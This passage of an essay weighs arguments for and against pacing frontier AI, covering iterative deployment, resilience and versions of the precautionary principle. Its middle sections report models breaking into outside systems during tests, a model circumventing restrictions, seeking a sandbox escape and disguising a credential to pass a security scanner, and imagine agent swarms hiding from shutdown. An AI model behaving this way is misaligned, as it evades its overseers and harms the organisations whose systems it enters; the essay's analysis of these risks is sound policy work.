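Castro makes a stronger argument when he says that extinction requires a long chain of events. An AI would have to become vastly more capable, acquire goals that conflict with human interests, and gain enough autonomy and resources. People would then have to fail to detect or contain it, and it would have to overcome any remaining obstacles.

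The probability of a chain like this falls quickly with each added step. If each of the five steps has a 50% chance, given the ones before it, the whole chain has a chance of about 3%. Reaching Hubinger's 10% requires about 63% at each step. At 10% a step, the total is only one in 100,000, although that still comes to 80,000 deaths on average. The later steps are also more likely if the first one happens, because a vastly more capable system would presumably find it easier to get resources and to hide.

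Breaking the total into steps is useful because each step can then be judged against evidence. Castro wrote that researchers had demonstrated pieces of the chain in controlled settings. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' real systems during tests. Those break-ins were very far from extinction, but they make failures of containment look more likely. Castro also cited the limits of household robots and self-driving cars as signs that the technology is immature. This is weaker evidence, since the takeover of the internet that Amodei fears would not require robots.

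Castro then cites earlier predictions of catastrophe. Engineers once imagined "grey goo", self-replicating nanomachines that would consume the world, and some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole and swallow the planet. Neither happened. But physicists had a good reason to dismiss the black hole, because cosmic rays have been striking the Earth at higher energies than the collider's for billions of years without destroying it. There is no comparable evidence for the safety of advanced AI. Grey goo hasn't happened because nobody has built the machines, so we can't infer from its absence what they would do. A fair list would also include warnings that came true, such as those about asbestos.

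### Whether better models make AI safer

More capable models could help with safety as well as threaten it. Castro argues that a stronger AI could be better at recognising dangerous actions and following constraints. It could also help researchers find software vulnerabilities, study the inside of other models and test safeguards. Amodei's view that the models of 2023 were too weak to justify slowing down gives this argument some support.

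But attackers can use the same tools. Whether a new model makes a hospital's network safer depends largely on whether the people who patch the network get the model before attackers do. This is a stronger argument for staged release, which is itself a form of caution, than for speed.

Finding holes in software is also a different job from aligning a superintelligence. Lifland (2026) doubts that researchers are within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align one, even if AI speeds up their work (*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). To settle the matter, someone would have to measure how much a new model speeds up safety research and how much it speeds up the building of its successor. Neither Castro nor Lifland makes this comparison.

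### Whether rules protect the largest companies

Complying with a rule often costs large and small companies roughly the same amount. An approval process that costs $5 million is trivial for a company planning a billion-dollar training run but fatal for a start-up with $8 million in the bank. Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation* calls this "cronyism in the name of safety".

Thierer's evidence comes mostly from American medical regulation. In the revised edition, he quotes the venture capitalist Tim Chang, who says he runs away from any business plan that needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin also called health "a painful business to be in" because of the regulation. Google was a large company, so the rules seem to have deterred large newcomers as well as small ones, which somewhat complicates the argument. In *Testimony, Hearing on “AI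 Regulation and the Future of US Leadership”*, Thierer later warned a congressional subcommittee that American AI developers risked being squeezed between overzealous European regulation and excessive state and local rules at home.

Wilson (2024), in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety*, replied that safety testing is cheap compared with training a frontier model, and that training costs do far more to concentrate the market. Legislators can also spare small companies. According to an article in Lawfare, Amodei has repeatedly asked them to reduce the hurdles for companies that aren't working at the frontier. The objection is therefore stronger against rules for every business that builds or uses AI than against rules for the handful that train the largest models.

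Some advocates of caution also have doubts about how it would be put into practice. Under one popular plan, a company would have to convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, thinks nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case of this kind for a model capable enough to be dangerous. He expects companies would carry on much as before, "but now with a stamp of approval". Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes preparing for pacing that would target only development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm. It says even proponents of this plan aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides, especially if the government implements the rules badly.

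### Whether rivals would wait

The last argument is that caution at home leaves the technology to someone less careful. ITIF presents it as a lesson of history that nations which restrict inquiry fall behind. Many people who favor caution accept some of this. Amodei wrote that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) in July acknowledged that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. China's reaction to the September appeals did not suggest that it was eager to cooperate. According to the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, it called the idea a "Cold War tactic".

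This matters much less for a few weeks of testing before a release than for a halt of several years. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that AI safety measures affect the race so little that even the direction of the effect is uncertain. Companies have also used the race argument to oppose rules that had little to do with any race to superintelligence. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts how Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate in 2018 that restricting American work on things like facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors.

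The argument is much stronger against a long pause by one country. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and concedes that the American lead over China is far shorter than that. He concludes that the United States should pause at once to gain time and show that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international deal. If China insisted on racing, he would have American companies resume, but as slowly as they could without losing.

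## The case for learning through use and preparing to recover

The pause Lifland proposes is worthwhile only if he has judged the danger roughly right. Andreessen's case for moving quickly likewise depends on the cures arriving. People who would rather learn from experience distrust both forecasts. They think a society discovers most of a technology's dangers by using it, and should prepare to recover from them.

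### Trial and error, or trial without error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, of Berkeley, made the general case for learning through use in *Searching for Safety* (1988). According to *Carrying the Fire*, an essay on his work, he began from two ways of managing risk: "trial and error, and trial without error". Under the second, nobody may try something until they have shown that it will do no harm. Wildavsky thought this rule made people less safe, because they learn which things are harmful largely by trying them, and because a society that forbids trying something new keeps the older dangers it might have removed.

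He had already used the phrase in April 1979, just after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Wildavsky (1979, in *Trial Without Error*) denied in a letter to *American Scientist* that the accident refuted his claim that taking no risks is the highest risk of all. Safety also costs money, which itself protects people by buying better food, safer neighbourhoods and more visits to the doctor. In *Risks in the Modern World*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, draws out his minimum test, that a safety rule must save more people than it kills.

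Wildavsky contrasted resilience with anticipation, in which a central authority predicts and prevents dangers. A government that fears an epidemic could stockpile a vaccine against the strain it expects, or it could pay for laboratories and spare hospital beds that would help against any strain. The stockpile is better if the government predicts the strain correctly, but nearly useless otherwise.

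Wildavsky therefore favoured anticipation when people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it. If either is missing, he favoured resilience, because a society can move general resources to wherever the trouble turns out to be. He accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. Ten years earlier, in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had written that if the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover.

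Advanced AI fits these conditions badly. Its dangers are hard to predict, which favours resilience, but some might be impossible to recover from, which favours anticipation.

### AI as normal technology

The best-known application of this argument to AI is *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades.

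They separate several steps that people often treat as one. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model, and innovation turns the method into products. Diffusion is the spread of adoption through a society, which may require new working habits, kinds of organisation and laws. Most benefits and harms arise when people use a system, so a sudden jump in what models can do need not have sudden effects.

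People who favor learning through use cite electricity as their main precedent. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, the gains hardly showed in productivity statistics. Factory owners found that electrification saved them little until they redesigned the whole building around a production line and changed how they hired and trained workers.

Safety concerns slow the adoption of AI further. The health-software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and it looked accurate in the company's own tests. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it was partly predicting something a doctor had already noticed. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that such failures give hospitals and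 insurers reason to keep adopting AI slowly. The example also supports their claim that risks are hard to establish before deployment, though a more careful test could have caught this fault without endangering a patient.

Their evidence on general use has weakened since they wrote. They cite a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Those figures predate agents that can work for hours without supervision.

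### Resilience instead of restricted access

Kapoor and Narayanan oppose most attempts to limit who can obtain powerful AI, a policy they call nonproliferation. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so they think governments would need ever harsher restrictions to get the same effect. They also think the policy is brittle. If it relies on keeping a model secret, a single theft of the model's weights defeats it. If it leaves only a few models on the market, a flaw in one affects every product that uses it, much as worms (programs that copy themselves from computer to computer) spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

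Supporters of learning through use would put defences closer to the harm. A would-be bioterrorist with good instructions still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. A company that screens orders for synthetic DNA can stop that person whether the instructions came from a chatbot or a library.

They sort their proposals into four groups:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets;
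- building the capacity to respond, through research on risks, transparency rules for developers and more technical expertise in government;
- direct defences, including early-warning systems, compulsory reporting of harmful events and protection for whistleblowers;
- spreading AI and the power to regulate it, through open models, competition and several regulators instead of one.

They say the first three groups of measures will help however AI develops, but concede that those in the last group could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend pursuing the last group cautiously and being ready to change course. Changing course will be difficult once a model's weights are public.

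### How the argument has held up in 2026

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, the two insist that their timeline never depended on models ceasing to improve. They expect slow effects even from rapid progress, so they don't count a new breakthrough as evidence against their view. Their position is consistent, but it means that the latest models' ability in mathematics or coding can't settle the argument. Settling it requires evidence of how quickly people put the models to work and how much harm follows.

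The guide names one development that would make them more likely to be wrong, recursive self-improvement, but they wrote that the field was nowhere close to it. A year later Amodei gave it as the main reason progress had accelerated. In August 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor, in *At a glance*, a list of their essays, summarised their latest finding as "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research", based on early evidence from two case studies. This finding and Amodei's claim could both be true, since agents might speed up research a great deal by writing code and running experiments that people designed.

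In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson asked whether AI is normal at all. By Kapoor and Narayanan's account, he concluded that it isn't, because its risks can surprise even its developers, and that governments may therefore have to keep some products off the market. Their reply in May 2026, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, made their most important concession, that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. Slow diffusion may protect office workers from sudden unemployment, but it does little to protect a hospital from a criminal who downloads a model.

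To limit misuse, they rely on defenders keeping up with attackers. They point out that fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks, have for years found holes faster than any person. Anyone can download fuzzers, yet they became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. The same essay admits that earlier transitions were painful, when 15-year-olds could bring down major websites, and that many schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended today.

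This approach also allows for upfront risk assessment. Kapoor and Narayanan think restrictions can gain a few months at most, but they say voluntary testing before release could give defenders useful time to prepare. They also say governments have done little with the time so far, and call the policy response "underwhelming". This weakens their case in practice, because a regulator who allows a dangerous model onto the market on the grounds that society could become resilient is relying on defences that nobody has yet funded.

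### Iterative deployment

OpenAI calls its version of the argument iterative deployment. A company releases gradually stronger systems and uses what it learns from each to make the next one safer. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued that a gradual transition would give people and institutions time to understand the technology and write rules for it.

In 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* based the case for learning through use on the company's current view that AI progress is continuous, so today's system is a good guide to the next. If AI's abilities instead arrived in one leap, developers could prepare only by treating today's weaker systems with exaggerated caution. OpenAI said it had done this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model that it at first held back. Miles Brundage, its former policy lead, disputed this account. Fortune (2025) reported his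 argument that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in increments and shared lessons at each step, which was already iterative deployment. If he is right, iterative deployment is compatible with holding a model back, and the disagreement is over how long each step should last.

In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026), OpenAI described an example of learning through use. It had given a few of its staff access to a model built to work alone for very long periods, but paused access after the model got around restrictions in ways that the company's tests had missed. Engineers turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions and can stop the session. When they replayed some of the original situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and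 OpenAI judged everything the safeguards missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

The staff found the faults before any customer had the model, which is good evidence for releasing in small steps but weaker evidence that small steps are enough. In one of the failures, the model spent about an hour looking for a way out of its sandbox (the sealed environment meant to contain it), then posted its work on the public internet. OpenAI also chose which examples to publish, and that same month it disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face.

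### The tools this approach needs

Learning from use depends on recording what goes wrong. Kapoor and Narayanan want reporting to be compulsory because the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of failures, draws on news reports and so contains only what journalists found newsworthy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also calls on companies and governments to develop incident reporting and response, and acknowledges gaps in putting them into practice.

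Monitoring shortens the time between a failure and its discovery. Rollback, which means withdrawing a system or returning to an earlier version, limits the harm that follows. A company can roll back a system on its own servers in minutes.

The approach also favours rules for particular uses over rules for models in general. An insurer might use AI both to read scanned forms and to refuse claims. Kapoor and Narayanan object to labelling all of insurance "high-risk", because these two tasks differ more from each other than insurance does from many other industries. Clear rules can even speed up adoption, as the US aviation regulator's 2016 requirements did for small drones.

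The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found current resilience efforts "uneven and largely untested". Procedures for responding to cyberattacks are fairly mature, while tools for detecting AI-generated content are still at an early stage.

### When a society can afford to learn from failure

People can learn safely from a failure if they survive it, if they can see it, and if it develops more slowly than they can respond. A simple model shows how these conditions interact. Suppose a failure starts by doing an amount of harm *H*, which doubles every *d* days. People take *v* days to notice it and another *r* days to stop it. By then the harm has grown to

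*H* × 2^((*v* + *r*)/*d*),

and this has to be smaller than *S*, the largest harm from which the society could recover.

Suppose a rogue program starts on 10 computers and doubles its reach every day. If defenders notice it after 7 days and stop it 3 days later, it will have reached about 10,000 machines. If they notice it after 20 days and again take 3 days to stop it, it will have reached about 84 million. A real outbreak would slow down as it ran out of computers to infect, but the calculation shows why a hidden failure can be much worse than a visible one, even if the repair takes no longer.

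The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 met the conditions. American share prices plunged within minutes and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour, and Kapoor and Narayanan note that automated trading probably played a part. The failure was visible because exchanges record every trade. It happened too fast for officials to respond, but an automatic five-second halt on a Chicago futures exchange gave buyers time to return. Exchanges then cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices, which was a form of rollback. Within weeks, regulators introduced circuit breakers that paused trading in a large company's shares if the price moved by 10% in five minutes. The five-second halt had to be installed beforehand, but that did not require anyone to predict this particular crash.

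A loss of control over advanced AI may fail all three conditions. Amodei fears that a swarm of agents could take over much of the internet. Agents trying to avoid being stopped have a reason to hide, and the model in OpenAI's July example had already disguised a password-like credential to get it past a security scanner. The agents could copy themselves in seconds, while hospitals can take weeks to install a software update. Officials would hesitate to stop them because that might mean shutting down networks that deliver food, power and medical care.

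*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) accepts that some loss-of-control incidents would be impossible to recover from, and treats resilience as a way to keep incidents from becoming that severe. It also proposes ways to help people survive a shutdown, such as national plans for supplying food and water, so that officials would be more willing to order one. These plans would also be useful in other disasters, but they would not help against a system already too powerful to shut down.

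Kapoor and Narayanan would answer that the limits on an AI's power should be outside the system, where it can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, a bank's cap on transfers doesn't depend on how the program requesting a transfer behaves. But a sandbox is also an outside limit, and models broke out of several in 2026. Those failures were small enough for developers to learn from, but whether the lessons help them contain a much stronger system depends on OpenAI's assumption, itself a forecast, that each system resembles the next.

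## The precautionary principle and its critics

Nobody can check OpenAI's assumption until the next system exists, so someone has to decide how to act before there is evidence. The best-known answer is the precautionary principle, under which people may or must act against a serious threat before anyone has proved it. The idea goes back to the 1970s, when German lawmakers restricted substances they suspected of damaging forests and the sea. Supporters often cite asbestos, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* does. For years people disregarded its danger to the lungs because nobody had proved the connection, and by the time someone had, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

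### The Rio and Wingspread texts

Governments agreed on the most quoted version of the precautionary principle at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, a state may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage". Governments can still do nothing if the measure costs too much, or if they have a reason other than uncertainty.

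In January 1998 the Science and Environmental Health Network hosted about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. The resulting *Wingspread Statement* is much more demanding. It calls for precautions when an activity threatens human health or the environment, even if cause and effect are not fully established, and places the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public". It does not require the harm to be serious or irreversible, or the precautions to be cost-effective. It also calls for an open and democratic process that includes the people who might be affected and considers every alternative, including no action.

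Principle 15 covers only the environment, and an AI that escapes from its developer is not obviously an environmental threat. The Wingspread participants wanted precaution in "all human endeavors". *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on international law, argues that the principle still applies to AI because it has already spread from the environment to public health and to dangerous technologies in general.

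The economist Alan Randall expressed such rules as a formula. If the evidence for a threat is stronger than some level *E*, and the threat is more serious than some level *T*, people should choose a remedy more powerful than some level *R*. The table gives *E*, *T* and *R* for Rio, Wingspread, the UN's 1982 World Charter for Nature and an invented rule about AI.

| Version | Threat | State of the evidence | Response |
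|---|---|---|---|
| Rio | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Short of full scientific certainty | Do not use the uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread | Harm to health or the environment | Cause and effect not fully established | Take precautions, with the burden of proof on the proponent |
| World Charter for Nature | Possible adverse effects on nature | Effects not fully understood | Do not proceed |
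| Invented rule for AI | Human extinction | A plausible mechanism | Do not release until outside testers have examined the system |

The Rio Declaration is the standard example of a weak version of the precautionary principle, because it only rules out scientific uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing. A strong version requires precautions on fairly slight evidence, and usually requires the proponent of an activity to show that it is safe.

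Critics often call the weak version trivial, since no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking a precaution. But people did demand it about asbestos, and Daniel Castro comes close to doing so about AI when he opposes a slowdown partly because nobody can calculate the probability of extinction. If governments extended Rio's wording to AI, that reason would not be enough by itself, and he would have to show that a slowdown would do more harm than good.

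According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the strong version requires a product's proponents to show that it meets a set standard of safety, where previously opponents had to show danger to a set standard. This is often misunderstood as requiring a company to prove its product completely safe, which no company could do. A company that has to show safety has a reason to run tests, while one that can sell until somebody proves harm may prefer not to look. The law professor Noah Sachs defends the strong version partly on this ground in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*.

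### Sunstein's objection

The best-known critic is Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar then at the University of Chicago. In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), he accepted the weak versions as "unobjectionable and important" and criticized only the strong one. He interpreted it as requiring regulation of anything that might endanger health, safety or the environment, however speculative the evidence or high the cost. To avoid an absurd reading, he added that the risk must have some scientific plausibility.

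He objects to this rule because nobody can obey it, not because it is too cautious. Regulation carries possible risks as well. A government that insists on long trials for new medicines protects patients from bad drugs but also keeps good drugs from patients who need them. Closing nuclear power stations removes one danger, but the country may then burn more coal. The expense of a rule can also cause deaths, as Wildavsky had argued.

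Sunstein's example of this last effect is arsenic in American drinking water. In the worst case, the arsenic allowed under the old limit of 50 parts per billion was killing more than 100 people a year. A stricter limit of 10 parts per billion would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as six people. By the lowest estimate he cites, society loses one life for every $7 million it spends on regulation, so the stricter limit could kill nearly 30 people a year. It might also push households on to private wells, which have high levels of contamination. Sunstein doesn't vouch for the $7 million figure, but under the strong version a plausible possibility of harm is enough to rule out an option, so a regulator who follows it has to reject both limits and any limit in between. He concludes in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that the strong version "leads in no directions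 at all".

Sunstein argues that so many people find the precautionary principle useful because they see only some of the risks. People dislike losing what they have more than they like gaining something of the same value, so they give more weight to a new danger than to a cure they never had. They tend to trust nature, even though diseases are natural. They also notice dangers that come easily to mind, such as air crashes, and overlook others, such as heat waves.

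### The objection applied to AI

Suppose a company has built a model that might speed up the search for cancer drugs but might also help someone make a pathogen. A strong version of the precautionary principle rules out release, since the pathogen is a plausible and serious danger. But cancer kills roughly 10 million people a year. If the model has even a 1% chance of bringing a cure forward by one year, withholding it means 100,000 more deaths on average, so the same principle forbids withholding it. A staged release has the same problem, because it exposes some people to the danger while others wait for the cure.

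There are substitute risks too. If a careful company holds back, customers may turn to a careless one.

Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics Is the Precautionary Principle Helpful*, from the University of Texas, makes much the same argument and concludes that nobody can judge whether suffering AI's harms would be worse than forgoing its benefits. That conclusion goes too far. Sunstein's objection shows that a rule triggered by any plausible risk can't choose between two risky options, but it doesn't show that the risks are the same size or that we can't learn anything about them. Randall replied to Sunstein similarly, pointing out that most versions of the principle require a severe threat and that the dangers of acting and of not acting are seldom equal.

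In *The Precautionary Principle as a Basis for Decision Making* (2005), Sunstein proposes balancing costs against benefits instead. This is at least possible for arsenic, but for a frontier model it requires a probability of catastrophe, and nobody has a good estimate. Advanced AI combines large benefits with a possible catastrophe whose probability nobody can specify, and Sunstein acknowledges, in a remark quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, that some of the hardest cases have this combination.

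### A minimum of plausibility

One way to repair the principle is to ignore threats that don't meet some standard of evidence. The philosopher David Resnik proposes taking "reasonable measures" against threats that are both plausible and serious. He considers a threat plausible if there are scientific arguments that it could happen, such as a precedent, an analogy or an explanation that fits what we already know. Someone can therefore find a threat plausible and still think it will almost certainly never happen.

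This rules out Pinker's killer gerbils, which have neither a mechanism nor a precedent. Loss of control over AI has more support, because models broke out of test environments several times in 2026. Those incidents are precedents for at least one link in Castro's chain, although the later links still have none. An AI that tries to exterminate humanity is a much larger extrapolation from those incidents than one that hijacks many computers.

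But requiring threats to be plausible doesn't answer Sunstein, who had already allowed for such a requirement. The philosopher Daniel Steel explains in the opening chapter of *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that if the harm done by the precaution also meets the standard, the rule still recommends both for and against the precaution. Cancer patients dying while they wait for a drug is surely a plausible harm. The requirement excludes far-fetched threats on both sides but doesn't resolve conflicts between serious ones.

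### Whether advanced AI meets Gardiner's conditions

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to rescue the principle by narrowing it. He started from the maximin rule, which tells people to compare the worst result of each option and choose the option whose worst result is least bad. On its own this is a poor rule. If one option pays either 7 or 6 and another pays either 15 or 5, maximin picks the first, giving up a possible 15 to avoid losing a single point. Gardiner therefore limits it to cases that meet four conditions, which he adapted from the philosopher John Rawls:

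1. nobody can know the probabilities, or the estimates are extremely insecure;
2. the people deciding care relatively little about what they could gain above the minimum that caution guarantees;
3. the options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes;
4. the threats are realistic.

Extinction from AI seems to meet condition 1, because the available estimates are only informed guesses. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson warns against treating such guesses like casino odds, a mistake he calls the "tuxedo fallacy". More ordinary harms don't meet the condition. For example, a hospital can count how often a model misreads a scan, and it should then use that number instead of maximin.

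Human extinction is about as unacceptable as an outcome can be, so release meets condition 3 if it could lead to extinction. But caution also has to guarantee something better. In Steel's summary of Gardiner, the precaution must assure that the catastrophe will not happen. One company that holds back its model cannot guarantee this, since a rival can build another. A worldwide agreement with inspections would come much closer, if anyone could negotiate one. The 2026 break-ins make a loss of control more realistic than it was, which supports condition 4, but people who reject the whole extinction scenario will probably say the condition is not met.

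The two sides of the AI dispute disagree mainly about condition 2. Gardiner thinks his rule suits climate change, where it is at least arguable that caution costs relatively little. According to Manson's review of *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Steel says an effective carbon tax would reduce the world's economic output by 1% to 3.5% by 2050. With AI, the possible gains include the cures that Amodei hopes for. About 60 million people die every year. If AI could eventually prevent half of those deaths, each week of delay to AI development as a whole would mean more than half a million additional deaths, and it is hard to see how anyone could care little about that.

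This calculation assumes that each week a model waits delays the cures by a week, which is very doubtful. Clinical trials take years, and researchers can keep using the previous model while testers examine the new one. A six-week test may therefore come fairly close to meeting condition 2, but a ten-year halt to all development almost certainly fails it for anyone who believes Amodei's forecast. People who think the forecast is fantasy can accept the halt more easily, because they don't think they are giving up much.

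The economist Jonathan Aldred interprets the condition differently, to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. On his reading, a person can care a great deal about curing cancer and still refuse to risk humanity's survival for it. Many people would agree, though someone with a year to live might not.

Minimax regret, a second decision rule, gives more weight to missed benefits. It compares each result with the best result available in the same circumstances and picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing a model saves 100 million lives if it is safe and causes 60 million deaths if it is dangerous, while holding it back changes nothing.

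| Millions of lives | The model is safe | The model is dangerous | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | +100 | −60 | −60 | 60 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Maximin favours holding back, while minimax regret favours release. The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret as a precautionary rule because it counts forgone benefits. Hansson prefers maximin because he thinks precaution means avoiding the worst case. But if a dangerous model would kill all 8 billion people, the largest regret from releasing it is 8 billion lives, and both rules favour holding back. So the choice of rule matters most for disasters smaller than the benefits at stake. Gardiner needs condition 4 because neither rule uses probabilities, and each would give the same answer whether the chance of disaster were one in ten or one in a billion.

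Steel complains that Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy. Nearly everyone would take a precaution that required little sacrifice and was sure to prevent a catastrophe. People disagree about precautions that require large sacrifices and might not work. In *There is no core to precaution* (2009), another critic goes further, using practices in navigation to argue that precaution comes in many forms that nobody can rank from weak to strong. Gardiner's rule still helps with AI because it shows that the two sides most need to settle how much good people lose by waiting.

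### Steel's consistency test

Steel keeps Randall's three adjustable parts and adds rules for adjusting them. One is that uncertainty must not be a reason to do nothing about a serious threat. Another, proportionality, requires consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that nobody may justify a precaution with a version of the principle that also recommends against that precaution. Efficiency means that people should choose the least costly precaution that meets the consistency requirement. EU regulators have their own proportionality test.

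One version of the precautionary principle requires halting any activity that could plausibly kill a million people. This version fails because it also prohibits the precaution: halting all AI development for ten years could plausibly kill a million people by delaying medical treatments. A version that applies only to threats of human extinction avoids this problem. Leaving cancer uncured would be terrible, but it wouldn't wipe out humanity, so the rule would not prohibit the halt. Sunstein's objection that the principle leads to paralysis therefore does not apply to this version.

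The problem can return if a halt raises the risk of extinction in some other way. A stronger AI might have stopped a terrible pandemic, or the halt might leave a reckless developer in the lead. Because someone can always imagine such a scenario, the knowledge condition has to require a plausible mechanism from both sides. A reckless rival is plausible when one careful company stops alone, but much less plausible when every developer stops under inspection. A joint halt therefore passes Steel's test more easily than a unilateral one.

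Efficiency then favours moderate measures. Steel's rule selects six weeks of testing and a limit on access over a pause if they would reduce the danger as much, but not if testers can't find the dangers that matter.

Manson, a philosopher who has also written about the structure of the principle, has two objections to this scheme. The first is that Steel never says exactly what a catastrophe is. Steel counts severe harm to many millions of people from climate change as catastrophic and the loss of a few per cent of world output as not, but most cases lie in between. With AI, somebody has to decide whether a year's delay in curing a common cancer is catastrophic, and whether a precaution passes the consistency test can depend on that decision.

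Manson also thinks Steel counts harms two or three times, because Steel wants precaution in both the science and the decision. For example, a tester might read an ambiguous result pessimistically and report it to a regulator. If the government has already told the regulator to lean towards caution, and the regulator then applies a strict rule written for AI, the same worry counts three times. Nobody reading the final decision could tell how much of it came from the evidence. The tester could avoid this by reporting the uncertainty plainly and leaving the caution to the regulator.

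### One release or a hundred

None of these versions specifies how much activity to judge at once. Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, shows why this matters in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025). Each slightly stronger model adds a very small risk and offers a sizeable benefit, so a regulator who judges each one separately will probably approve it. But the whole series may carry a risk that no regulator would accept.

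Suppose each release carries a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, independent of the others. After 100 releases, the chance that at least one has led to catastrophe is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%, even though no single release stands out as reckless. Vredenburgh adds that the threshold for caution is usually vague, so even a regulator who knows the total risk is approaching it can tell themselves that one more model makes no difference.

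She finds nothing in the principle to determine which scope is correct, and she doubts that politicians will choose the wider one, given their record on climate change. An obvious fix would be to cap the total risk. If society would accept a 1% chance of catastrophe overall, ten of these releases would use it up. But setting a cap requires estimating probabilities, which people turned to the precautionary principle to avoid. In practice, the cap would have to rest on something testers can measure, such as a capability threshold.

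### The innovation principle

Some opponents of precaution propose a rival rule, the "innovation principle". *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), a paper on American attitudes to AI, describes the principle's supporters as wanting to promote development with as little regulation as possible. This is close to More's proactionary principle. Such a strong form has the same fault as strong precaution, because it ignores one set of losses. A milder form would only require regulators to consider a rule's effect on innovation before adopting it.

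Kim Kaivanto, an economist at Lancaster University, argues in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (2025) that the mild forms of the two principles are compatible. A regulator estimates the expected loss from wrongly stopping an innovation and divides it by the expected loss from wrongly allowing it. The regulator stops the innovation if the ratio is low, allows it if the ratio is high, and waits and monitors if it is in between.

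In the earlier invented example, 2% of systems were dangerous, so the expected loss from wrongly stopping a system was 98% of its benefit *B*, or 0.98*B*. When a dangerous system caused a loss of 20*B*, the expected loss from wrongly allowing one was 0.4*B*, and the ratio of the first expected loss to the second was about 2.5. If a dangerous system causes a loss of 100*B* instead, the ratio falls to about 0.5, and the case for a red light is far stronger. In this framework, precaution and innovation differ by degree, and the choice between them depends on estimates of probabilities, losses and benefits.

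Regulators can learn some of those numbers in a regulatory sandbox, in which a company tries out a product under supervision for a limited time and on a limited scale. However, Kaivanto thinks this method is poorly suited to general-purpose models. A sandbox for a loan-approval program can show what a wrong refusal costs. But there is no definite list of the errors that a model can make when it writes software, answers medical questions and chats with lonely teenagers, so nobody can credibly work out the ratio. His reconciliation therefore works better for narrow AI products than for the general-purpose models that people are arguing about.

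### Whether older frameworks fit language models

Bronwyn Howell of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, makes a broader version of this complaint in *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024). The paper uses medicines as the model of precaution. A drug company tests its product in the laboratory and then on people, must meet a safety standard before selling it, and watches for side effects afterwards. Howell argues that regulators applied this kind of risk management to an older generation of AI, which found patterns in large data sets, and that it doesn't suit language models.

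Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, bases her argument on the difference between risk and uncertainty. Managing a risk means listing the possible outcomes and estimating how likely each one is. With a language model, people don't know all the outcomes, partly because the model is complex and partly because the workplaces and families it enters are too. Howell concludes that rules based on risk management can't prevent harms that nobody could have foreseen, and that some harm is inevitable while society learns.

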